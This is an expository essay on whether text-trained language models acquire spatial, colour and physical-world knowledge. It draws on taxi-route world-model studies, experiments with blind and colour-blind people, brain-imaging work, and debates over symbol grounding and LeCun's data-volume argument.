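In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later found that, despite these failures, the random-walk model's activations contained a direction for nearly every intersection. When they replaced the direction for the taxi's current intersection with the one for another, the model chose the right next turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 tests, compared with 8 per cent when they used the direction for a random intersection. The model also had an internal compass that pointed to the destination. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations.

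According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes mistakes because it misrepresents the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections in a small space, so their directions overlap. When a taxi has driven a long way and is still far from its destination, which is very rare in the training data, the signal for its position weakens and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. The model then makes a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. These errors appear as nonexistent streets on a map drawn from the model's routes.

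Strengthening the correct position after every move raised success under detours from 63 to 72 per cent and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. This supports the explanation, although much of the shortfall remained. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers helped a great deal on the taxi task, while widening each layer hardly helped, perhaps because tracking a position takes many successive steps.

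Vafa and colleagues' criticism still applies to the other two models. In the random-walk model, a probe could identify the intersection a turn leads to for 89 per cent of legal turns. For the models trained on shortest and nearly shortest routes, the figures were 24 and 12 per cent. Efficient routes never show where a wrong turn leads, so they leave out much of the information that a map needs. This resembles reporting bias, in which text omits facts that people leave unsaid, but here the gaps come from turns that drivers don't take.

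Route sequences also differ from ordinary text in ways that make it risky to apply the result to language models. The taxi models had only arbitrary labels for the intersections and a list of turns. Ordinary text includes street names, distances and the directions of towns from one another, and it describes the same place in many ways. On the other hand, the random-walk model was trained on 4.7 billion tokens about fewer than 10,000 streets, which is far more coverage than most facts about the world get.

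Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in general language models, using puzzles about seating three people in three seats. Llama-3-70B solved 98 per cent of the puzzles when the clues fixed every seat. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.25. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

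### Drawing through code

A model that outputs only text can show how it arranges objects in space by writing a program that draws them. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on drawing shapes, objects and whole scenes in four programming languages. It scored each picture by how highly CLIP ranked the correct caption among all the captions in the same category, a measure that agreed well with human judgement.

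The models could draw a row of bicycles and a birthday cake shaped like a car, but they did worse as the subjects became more complex. They often got textures and exact shapes wrong and left gaps between objects that should touch. They also had trouble arranging several shapes in specific ways, and even drawing digits.

The models were much worse at recognising pictures from code than at drawing them. Sharma and colleagues asked people to draw objects and scenes, converted the strokes into code and had the models choose the right description from five, so guessing would give 20 per cent. GPT-3.5 got 23 per cent of the objects and 38 per cent of the scenes right, while GPT-4 got 23 and 21 per cent. A model can draw a frog by reproducing a familiar arrangement of green ovals, but to recognise someone else's frog it has to work out what an unfamiliar set of strokes looks like together.

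The models could improve their own drawings when researchers repeatedly told them that their code did not represent the subject accurately and asked how they could do better. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings scored nearly as well as GPT-4's, and better than the best of 20 separate attempts. The prompt gave no details about what was wrong, so the improvements must have come from knowledge that the model had not used in its first attempt.

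Sharma and colleagues then used the drawings to train a vision model without any photographs. To test it, they froze the model and trained a simple classifier on its output to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. The classifier was right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent when the vision model was trained without GPT-4's drawings. It was right 4 per cent of the time with an untrained vision model and 56 per cent with one trained on real photographs.

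Much of the benefit of training on the drawings may come from seeing varied edges, colours and shapes of any kind. The vision model scored 24 per cent when trained on fractals and 38 per cent when trained on images that a program called StyleGAN generated without any text, slightly more than when trained on the drawings. The result therefore doesn't show that the drawings taught the model what frogs and bicycles look like.

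A stricter drawing test is to have models draw something they can't reproduce from memory. *Reasoning or Reciting?* has them draw objects upside down or turned on their side, without using a ready-made rotation command. They also have to add a straight line at the top of the picture and transform it the same way, which checks that they have understood the instruction.

Models have become better at recognising shapes from coordinates since Sharma and colleagues' experiment. Sidhu and Hockenmaier gave models lists of coloured blocks with their coordinates and asked what structures they formed. GPT-4o scored 53 out of 100 for naming the shapes, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 87. The small text-only Llama model's score rose from 23 to 93 after training on such lists. Models can still fail to make objects touch where they should, as in a recent drawing by GLM-5.2 of a cycling pelican with its feet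 off the pedals.

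## Evidence from blind and colour-blind people and from brain recordings

People born blind learn about colour without seeing it, as text-only models do. John Locke thought that no explanation could make such a person understand colour. He argued that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to mean how marigolds feel to the touch.

In the 1980s, the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied Kelli, a blind four-year-old who knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red and orange are similar to each other and different from blue and green, so they have learned something about how colours relate to each other without relying on sight.

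### Sorting animals without having seen them

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested how far this knowledge extends by comparing 20 adults who were blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers recorded the share of each group that put both in the same pile. They then correlated the two groups' shares across all pairs, as in RSA.

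The table also shows how well one person's piles matched those of the sighted group on average. The last column measures how easily sighted people put each feature into words. The score is higher when they described their piles in fewer words and chose the same words as each other.

| Feature | Blind group with sighted group | One blind person with sighted group | One sighted person with sighted group | Ease of description |
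|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on animals' colour, although colour is the easiest feature to describe. If they learned mostly by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should have done best on it. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers, but not that its breast is red.

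Their mistakes fit this explanation. Most land mammals have fur, and in another task half of the blind participants said that hippos do and 45 per cent said that rhinos do. Nearly all sighted participants said that both have bare skin. Fish generally have scales, and most blind participants said that sharks do, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Here the inference gave the better answer, because sharks have scales that are too fine to see easily.

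The clearest case was a task in which participants heard the names of three animals and picked the one with the most different shape. When the animals were a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 65 per cent of sighted people picked the parrot, since the other two have long necks and legs. But 63 per cent of blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

Blind participants also knew more about groups of animals than about the animals within them. Blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows in size, but only sighted participants consistently ranked bears above cows.

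### Descriptions, word counts and inference

The argument against learning from descriptions is weak in one step, because Kim and colleagues measured how easily people describe an animal's colour when asked, not how often they mention it in conversation. Reporting bias can make these very different. Kim and colleagues considered whether people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes, but knew of no evidence that they do.

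Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis found some evidence that ordinary talk is a poor guide to colour. They counted words in film and television subtitles and found that "elephant" appears more often with "white", "pink" and "blue" than with "gray". Other animals' names also appeared with misleading colours, because of black sheep, the Pink Panther and Red Lion hotels. A blind person might therefore hear many descriptions of animals and still know little about their colours.

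In *Reply to Ostarek et al* (2019), Kim and colleagues point out that blind people don't follow these counts. When blind participants named the colours of their piles, they were still more likely to give an animal's usual colour than an unusual one. People interpret what they hear, so someone who hears "this crow is white" can guess that most crows are not. This is good evidence against simple counting but doesn't make the original argument sound, because blind people could interpret descriptions well and still hear too few useful ones about colour.

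The experiments with bananas and other objects showed that large language models don't simply follow the counts either. Even much simpler systems can recover some of what blind people know. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, repeated the animal tasks with static embeddings. The similarities between the animals' vectors correlated with people's sorting, more strongly for shape than for colour. They also classified the animals' skin texture much better than chance by comparing each animal's vector with those of words such as "feathers" and "scales". The vectors also reflected the families that the animals belong to, so word statistics could also supply the knowledge needed for Kim and colleagues' inferences.

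Lewis and colleagues found a similar pattern for words about light, such as "twinkle", "flare" and "sparkle". In an earlier experiment, blind and sighted people's judgements of these words correlated at 0.90. The embeddings correlated at 0.63 with blind people's judgements and at 0.59 with sighted people's.

These results show that word statistics contain only part of the knowledge people have. Kim and colleagues' *Reply to Lewis et al* (2019) notes that blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the embeddings on every feature, and that the embeddings produced errors no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. Both sides agree that language is an important source of this knowledge, but they disagree about whether a learner needs to draw inferences from it. Kim and colleagues suggest that text-trained models would also do better if they made inferences, for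 example from lions having fur to bears having it. Static embeddings can make few such inferences, so their errors don't show what a full language model can learn from the same text.

### Why things have the colours they have

Knowing that bananas are yellow is different from knowing why two bananas are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested both kinds of knowledge. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, describes three experiments with 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people.

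In the first, participants named a common colour for each of 54 objects and judged how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour. Only half of the blind participants said bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But both groups expected two strawberries to match, as well as two stop signs, whose colour helps people recognise them. Both expected two books, which can be any colour, to differ.

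The second experiment used invented objects from an imaginary island so that participants could not rely on remembered facts. The objects included a green gem that the islanders used for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals at home. Participants saw or heard about one example of an object and judged whether the next one would have the same colour. Blind and sighted people again gave similar answers, and in both groups the answers depended on whether the object was natural and whether its colour had a purpose.

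In the third, participants explained why objects have their colours. For objects such as stop signs, about half of each group said the colour was a convention, and about a quarter said it made the object easier to see. Blind people lacked some facts that sighted children know, but they had learned general principles they could apply to new objects. They must have learned much of this from language, since touch and hearing reveal almost nothing about colour.

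In a later, related task, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have (*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*). The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, and bright colours served a purpose for only one object in each pair.

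The table's first column of figures gives the average correlation between one person's answers and those of a sighted reference group or GPT-4. The second compares the groups' average answers on the harder question of how much more colourful one object in a pair is than the other.

| Comparison | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
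| Blind people with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people with GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

Blind people's estimates correlated strongly (0.82) with separate ratings of how much colour helps an object do its job. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours grab their attention. Sighted people often mentioned books they owned. GPT-4's explanation for its answer about the instruction manual was "Most I've seen", although it received the question as text and has no manuals of its own to remember.

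Hauptman and colleagues take the results within pairs to mean that blind people and GPT-4 learn from language in partly different ways. But GPT-4 agreed with blind people at least as well as sighted people did, which suggests something closer to the opposite. These correlations are imprecise, however, because they are based on only 30 pairs. Hauptman and colleagues also describe this version of GPT-4 as trained exclusively on text, but GPT-4 is not a text-only model.

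For plain facts about colour, language models now do better than blind people. Hauptman and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly labels aardvarks brown and axolotls pink. They also cite *Learning about color from language* (2025), by Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, as evidence that modern models' answers match sighted people's intuitions. Smaller models sometimes fail, partly because of reporting bias. A blind person hears far less language than a large model is trained on, and forgets much of it, so gaps in blind people's knowledge of colour facts don't mean the facts are missing from text.

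### Burgundy meetings and the opposite of green

People also use colour to talk about things that have none, as in "green with envy". In *Statistical or embodied* (2025), Douglas Guilbeault, Ethan Nadler and colleagues tested whether understanding such metaphors requires experience of colour. They surveyed people with typical colour vision, colour-blind people and painters, and put the same questions to ChatGPT. Participants chose colours for abstract words and for invented ones such as "gricker", then interpreted familiar and new metaphors.

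Colour-blind people's colour associations were very similar to those of people with typical colour vision. GPT-3.5's answers were consistent but differed from people's. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, it linked "math" with blue more strongly than people did, and overwhelmingly linked "gricker" with green. USC Chan, one of the universities involved, reports that the model also had more trouble than people with new metaphors, such as "the meeting made him burgundy", and with naming the opposite of a colour. Painters were the most likely to use their physical experience of colour to make sense of new metaphors.

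Guilbeault and colleagues take these results as a sign that practice with colour adds something language doesn't. Working with pigments may well teach people how colours mix, darken and stain. But the experiment didn't randomly assign people to take up painting, and people who become painters may already think more about colour or enjoy metaphors more. Comparing the same people before and after a painting course would provide better evidence.

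The conclusion about language models is weaker. Nadler argues that language models "should nail color metaphors if the answer is purely statistical". That would follow only if GPT-3.5 had learned everything that text contains about colour, but later models did better on many of the tests described earlier, which shows that it hadn't. Repeated answers from one model also tend to vary less than answers from many people, which could help explain why the answers for "gricker" were so overwhelmingly green.

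Colour-blind people are also a less informative comparison than blind people. Someone with red–green colour blindness still sees blue, yellow and differences in lightness, so their agreement with others might come from language or from what they can see. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that colour-blind people linked colours to emotions much as others did, whether they saw a patch of the colour or read its name. The paper attributes this agreement mainly to language and general knowledge.

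Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who had been blind from an early age also thought of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. Language is apparently enough to teach people this association, though sight seems to strengthen it.

### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

Two people can give the same answer about a colour while relying on different parts of the brain. In *Two forms of knowledge representations in the human brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang and colleagues scanned blind and sighted people to see where the brain represents the colours of familiar objects. Some regions represented these colours only in sighted people, but part of the left anterior temporal lobe, towards the front of the brain, did so in both groups. Wang and colleagues conclude that the brain stores colour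 knowledge in two forms, one from the senses and another from language and reasoning.

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review, describes a similar split in how the brain represents similarities between colours. Activity in visual cortex reflected these similarities in sighted people, and activity in language regions reflected them in blind people. Both groups also share a non-visual form of colour knowledge, so even sighted people don't store everything they know about colour as something like a picture. A text-only model's knowledge of colour is more like this shared form.

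The two forms also interact. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex* (2025) reports that human visual cortex needs a connection to the language system to represent knowledge about objects, such as the red of a rose. However, *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) found that macaques, which lack a developed language system, also represent the colours of objects in their brains. Language may therefore have become part of how people store such knowledge, even though macaques can store it without language.

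Brain organisation can also look normal when the details of a person's knowledge differ. In *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* (2025), people born blind showed the usual specialised brain responses to words for living things. But they differed from sighted people more in their judgements of how similar two birds are than in their judgements about places. This matches the animal-sorting experiment, in which blind people did better on broad groups of animals than on the animals within each group.

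### Predicting visual cortex from captions

Researchers have also compared language models directly with human brain activity. In *Visual representations in the human brain are aligned with large language models* (2022; revised version published in a journal in 2025), Adrien Doerig and colleagues took captions that people had written for photographs of everyday scenes, computed a language model's vector for each caption, and used the vectors to predict brain activity in people looking at the photographs.

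The predictions worked well in the higher regions of visual cortex, which respond more to things like faces, places and food than to edges and patches of light. Vectors for whole captions predicted activity better than vectors for the separate words, so the accuracy depended partly on how the words fit together. Doerig and colleagues could also produce reasonable captions from brain activity.

*What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) compared how well different captions and five language models predicted brain activity. Machine-written captions often did better than the human-written ones used in earlier work. The best predictions came from the models' middle layers, shortly after the point where researchers think grammar and meaning emerge.

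The match depends on captions from someone or something that saw the photographs, as does the agreement between text and vision models. It shows that higher visual cortex organises scenes partly by what a good caption would mention, but it doesn't show that the vectors contain visual detail the caption left out.

A stricter comparison uses single concepts instead of captions that describe particular pictures. In *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (2024), text-only models still matched activity in the brain's visual network to a significant degree. In one comparison, the text-only Mistral did better there than CLIP and about as well as LXMERT, a model with vision. But models with vision generally did better than their text-only counterparts, and the differences were clearer for BERT than for newer models. In the brain's language network,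 static GloVe embeddings matched activity better than any of the more powerful text-only models did.

### Touch, movement and conversation

Blind people learn much of this knowledge without sight, but this doesn't show that it can be learned without a body, because they have handled bananas, stroked dogs, walked through rooms and heard birds fly off. They can also ask someone what a hippo looks like and get an answer suited to what they already know.

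Blind people's experiences affect what they know. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025), blind and sighted people used silent gestures to represent words. Blind people produced fewer gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but about as many for objects that people do handle. For "banana", people in either group might imitate peeling one. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) likewise reports that touch partly makes up for missing sight in blind people's concepts.

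Touch could explain the main result of the animal experiment. Locke thought that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because they had felt shapes before. Similarly, a blind person who has felt a dog's legs can better understand that a hippo has four short ones, but they have had no sensation to connect with the word "white". Kim and colleagues could not fully rule out this explanation. If it is right, blind people's knowledge of shape is weak evidence about what a text-only model could learn.

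The static embeddings provide some evidence against this explanation. They were learned from text alone but also matched people better on shape than on colour, so an animal's family may be enough to explain why shape is easier. However, they matched sighted people less well than blind people did on every feature. Touch, conversation or a better ability to draw inferences could explain this difference, and these are hard to tell apart by comparing groups of people because everyone grows up with a body. Testing large text-only models on the same animals would at least show how much of the difference remains when the learner can draw inferences but has never touched anything.

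## Does an AI need animal-style perception and action first?

Every person learns to look, move and handle things before learning to talk, and animals did so for hundreds of millions of years before language existed. Some researchers conclude that AI has to develop in the same order. Their argument has three premises:

1. General intelligence depends on skill in perceiving the physical world and acting in it.
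2. Text leaves out most of what that skill requires.
3. A system that starts with text cannot make up the difference later, for example with cameras or robot data.

The conclusion depends on the third premise, which often goes unstated. If that premise is false, developers could train a system on text first and teach it to see and move afterwards.

Supporters also disagree about what a text-only system is missing. Some think its words lack meaning because nothing connects them to the world. Others think there are things it will never be able to do. Only the second claim predicts that text-only systems will fail at something.

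### The symbol grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the computer itself, and not just to the people who read its output. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where definitions lead only to more Chinese words and never to an actual horse or cup.

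The problem grew out of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. People outside the room take him for a Chinese speaker, but he understands none of it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that Searle's argument also applies to neural networks, whereas Harnad criticised only symbolic AI, which works by applying rules to symbols. Harnad thought neural networks could be part of the solution.

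*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises that solution. The senses first produce copies of what reaches them, such as the shape of a horse on the retina. The learner then reduces these copies to the features that distinguish one category from another. A name attached to such a category is grounded, and combinations of grounded names can supply the rest of the language. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from the words "horse with stripes".

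This solution may need few grounded words. In 2016, Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues traced which words dictionaries use to define others, and found that about 1 per cent of a dictionary's words can define all the rest, directly or through other definitions. If a system had learned the relations among words well, grounding that 1 per cent could in principle ground the rest.

In *Language writ large*, Harnad (2025) still thinks that language models fall short. He distinguishes direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words. Indirect grounding depends on someone having the direct kind, and ChatGPT has none of its own, so he concludes that it understands nothing. He admits that its abilities surprise him and offers some "hunches" to explain them. One is that, in a large enough body of text, the pattern of statements comes to resemble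 what they describe. The experiments on colour and geography found something close to this.

A 2015 survey by Taniguchi's robotics group, *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, calls the symbol grounding problem ill-posed, because it arises only when engineers design a set of symbols first and then look for a way to attach them to the world. Symbols that a robot develops through its own experience would be connected to the world from the start. This objection is hard to apply to language models, because their words come ready-made from people but nobody designed their internal vectors.

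### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but after listening for long enough it can predict how each person will reply. It then cuts the cable and pretends to be one of them. It manages small talk, and when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus gets away with replying that it is a great idea. Then a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help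 because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

The octopus fails partly because it has heard so little. A person who knew about bears only from listening to two islanders chat would be no better prepared. A current language model has been trained on survival guides, hunting stories and descriptions of spears, and can give the islander sensible advice. The story therefore gives little reason to expect a model trained on most of the web to fail in the same way.

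Bender and Koller could reply that good advice would not show understanding, because the islander supplies the meaning by interpreting the message. That follows from their definition, since training text contains sentences but not the intentions behind them. But their argument would then concern only whether to call the system's success understanding. It would give no reason to expect that the islander will be eaten, or that there is any other limit on what the system can do.

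### The embodied Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine has to pass for a person in a typed conversation. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and colleagues, including LeCun, proposed an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal has to match the skill of the real one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump from tree to tree.

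Animals have been refining the abilities to perceive, move and adapt to new situations for more than 500 million years. Language appeared very recently, in one species that already had those abilities. Zador and colleagues infer from this evolutionary history that most of the difficulty lies in the abilities people share with other animals, and that an AI with them would be much closer to human intelligence.

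This is a good reason to expect squirrels to be hard to imitate, but a weaker reason to think that an AI has to imitate them first. Evolution could not have started with language, because there was nobody to talk to and nothing to read. Abilities evolved in an order that was possible under those conditions, whereas an AI developer starts with trillions of words that people have already written.

Harnad's preferred test, which he calls T3, would avoid some of this uncertainty. Turing's original test is his T2, and T3 requires a robot to match people in both words and physical actions. A system that passed T3 would have everything either side thinks necessary for competence. But a system that failed only the physical part could still be as capable as a person in science, law or programming.

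### LeCun's case in 2026

LeCun has been the best-known advocate of putting perception first. In April 2026, he said that current systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). In September, he told students in Paris that language models are not a viable route to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

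His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next from the current state of the world and a possible action. It could plan by trying out actions internally and choosing the ones that lead to the desired result. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he compares this to infants in high chairs, who at about eight months repeatedly throw toys on the floor to find out whether everything falls.

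He also argues that the way language models learn doesn't work for vision. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because the vocabulary is finite, but no system can do this for every possible next frame of a video. If a camera turns to show a new part of a room, the earlier frames don't determine what will be there. A system trained to predict every pixel therefore produces a blurred average. LeCun's JEPA models instead predict a simplified representation that leaves out unpredictable detail. If he is right, a language model would need a different training method as well as cameras.

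As evidence, LeCun says in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* that there are still no fully self-driving cars or domestic robots, and that no machine can match a house cat. These gaps are real, but self-driving systems learn from huge amounts of camera footage and driving data. Their limits show that physical skill is hard to learn even with perception, so those limits can't show that training on text is the cause.

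In October, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (The Korea Times, 2026) quoted him contrasting systems that understand the real world with "systems that understand language, which turns out to be easy". He meant this as a criticism, but it also weakens the first premise. If machines can become good at language, mathematics and programming while remaining worse than a cat at moving around a house, then those abilities don't depend on being able to move around as well as a cat does.

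### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun's most quoted argument compares how much data a young child and a language model receive. He assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and multiplies this by the rate at which the optic nerves carry data to the brain. The result depends on that rate, which differs between versions of the argument. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an early version with about two million nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* and the Chinese technology site IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* report later versions with much lower rates. In the table, a terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes.

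| Reported by | Training text | Rate of vision | Vision in four years | Vision ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 20 TB | 20 MB/s | 1,152 TB | 58 |
| Economist Writing Every Day | 100 TB | 1 MB/s | 58 TB | 0.6 |
| IT之家 | 20–30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60–90 TB | 2 MB/s | 115 TB | 1.3–1.9 |

The early version gave the child about 50 times as much data as the largest models. In July 2026, LeCun claimed only that the two amounts were about the same, although the headline in The Next Web suggested otherwise. The lower rates are more plausible. In 2006, Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, a second. Two eyes would send about 2.5 megabytes a second.

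The amount of available text is also uncertain. IT之家 reports that 20 to 30 trillion tokens is nearly all the public text on the internet. But Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text. At three bytes per token, the larger estimate is 900 TB, nearly eight times the child's 115 TB.

### What redundancy does to the comparison

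All these totals include bytes that contain no new information for the child. At two megabytes a second, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes. The two eyes also see nearly the same scene, each moment looks much like the one before, and a four-year-old has spent thousands of hours in the same few rooms.

Text is redundant too. In 1951, Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of English passages and estimated that each letter carries roughly one bit of new information. A token is about four letters long, so it carries about half a byte of new information rather than three bytes. On that estimate, 25 trillion tokens contain 12.5 TB of new information, or less if many pages repeat each other. The next table compares this with the child's 115 TB, using three invented values for the share of visual data that is new.

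| Share of vision that is new | New visual information | Compared with text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 58 TB | 4.6 times as much |
| 10% | 12 TB | 0.9 times as much |
| 1% | 1.2 TB | 0.09 times as much |

The child is ahead in the first row and far behind in the last. The right share is hard to estimate, partly because the retina removes a lot of redundancy before the signal reaches the optic nerve. The share may therefore be higher than one would guess from how well ordinary video files compress.

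LeCun accepts that video is redundant but regards this as an advantage. According to Le, he argues that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. He is partly right. Random noise has no redundancy, and nobody can learn anything from it. When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out the other side, the later frames are predictable only to someone who has learned that objects continue to exist when hidden. But the thousandth hour of video of the same wall is also redundant, and a system learns nothing from it. Redundancy is useful when it comes from patterns that apply to new situations, and we can't distinguish these patterns from repetition by counting bytes.

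The comparison therefore can't support LeCun's conclusion that "we're never going to get to human-level intelligence by just training on text". If the amounts of data are about equal, his argument has to depend on a difference in content. That difference may well exist, but showing it requires evidence about what can be learned from each source.

Blind children are a further problem for the argument, because they grow up with general intelligence despite losing almost all of LeCun's 115 TB. Their two auditory nerves have roughly 60,000 fibres between them, which would deliver about 3.5 TB in four years at one byte per fibre per second. *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong discussion, suggests including blind and deafblind people in comparisons like LeCun's, along with the images used to train leading models. Blind children's development is evidence against the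 importance of how much visual data a child receives, but not against the need for a body.

### Text as a projection of the world

Those who favour starting with text reject the second premise, that text leaves out most of what matters. In a 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called text a projection of the world and argued that a network has to learn about the world to predict text well. He used colour as an example, since text-only models learn that red is closer to orange than to blue. He also accepted that visual information gets into text slowly, so a model needs a great deal of text to learn what a few pictures would show.

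In geometry, a projection loses information, but several projections together can restore it. Suppose an object has coordinates (x, y, z). A shadow on the floor shows x and y, and a shadow on a wall shows x and z, so together they give all three. But if every shadow falls on the floor, no number of them will reveal the object's height, z.

Text is like many shadows of the world, because people with different interests wrote it. A cook, a chemist and a plumber write about different properties of water. Reporting bias makes it harder to learn what people seldom mention, but the tests with bananas showed that scale can make up for this. Scale can't help with anything that nobody describes, even indirectly.

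Anders Søgaard, a computer scientist who worked on some of the experiments on colours and cities, goes further in *Grounding the Vector Space of an Octopus* (2023), arguing that raw text is probably enough to learn what words refer to. Patterns of co-occurrence are similar across languages, and between language and perception, because they all reflect one fairly stable world. Translation systems can match the words of two languages without a dictionary by comparing the shapes of their vector spaces. Søgaard thinks a system could match words to things in the same way.

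Kawakita and colleagues matched GPT-4's colours to people's, which supports part of this. But such matching compares two structures, and text can supply only one of them. The other has to come from a system that perceives the world, as a camera's images or a person's judgements do.

Pavlick argues that if a mapping between a text-only model's concepts and a perceiving system's concepts preserved every concept and every relation, either system could in principle carry out any computation the other can, with the same result. She adds that researchers would still have to show that the two systems carry out the same computations. The matches measured so far, for colours and photographs, are far from exact. An approximate match may be enough to tell a cup from a bowl but not to judge how hard to grip either one.

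She also questions how much of meaning depends on perception. People understand "the first baby born on 1st July 2037" without being able to point to anyone. Experiments suggest that children still believe a raccoon is a raccoon however its looks or behaviour change. Text-only models might also inherit reference from the people who wrote the text, as readers do with her grandmother's name, though none of this would give a model the skills to act in the physical world.

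### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers addresses the first premise in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He argues that a "pure thinker", a being with no senses, is possible. This puts him at odds with Thomas Aquinas and many later philosophers, who held that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses. In the eleventh century, Avicenna had imagined a being similar to the pure thinker, a man floating in empty air who feels nothing but still knows that he exists. A pure thinker could also think about logic and mathematics.

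If Chalmers is right, a lack of senses doesn't by itself prove that a language model cannot think. But his argument is only about what is possible, so it doesn't show that any language model does think, or what training on text is likely to produce. A thinker without senses might be able to prove theorems but have no idea what red looks like and be very bad at predicting where a ball will land.

### Language as pooled experience

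The roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi has offered an explanation of why text contains so much about the physical world. In his collective predictive coding hypothesis, a community develops language to summarise what its members perceive. Each person perceives only part of the world, and their use of words depends partly on their own senses and partly on what others say.

He and his colleagues model this as a naming game between two agents who see the same object. The speaker suggests a word w′, and the listener, who currently uses the word w, accepts the suggestion with probability

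r = min(1, P(z | w′) / P(z | w))

Here z is the listener's internal representation of the object, based on its own senses. Suppose the listener calls an object a bowl and the speaker suggests "cup". If what the listener perceives is three times as likely for a bowl as for a cup, the listener accepts with probability 1/3. If what it perceives fits "cup" better, the listener always accepts. The agents take turns, and over many rounds their words settle into the pattern that a single mind with both agents' observations would reach, though neither agent has access to the other's senses.

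On this view, a language model learns from the combined sensory experience of everyone who has written anything. This fits the colour results well, both for models and for blind people. But the game pools only information that affects which words people choose. Two people can agree that something is a cup even if they grip it differently, and they never compare grips in the game.

### What an AI can inherit and what people leave out

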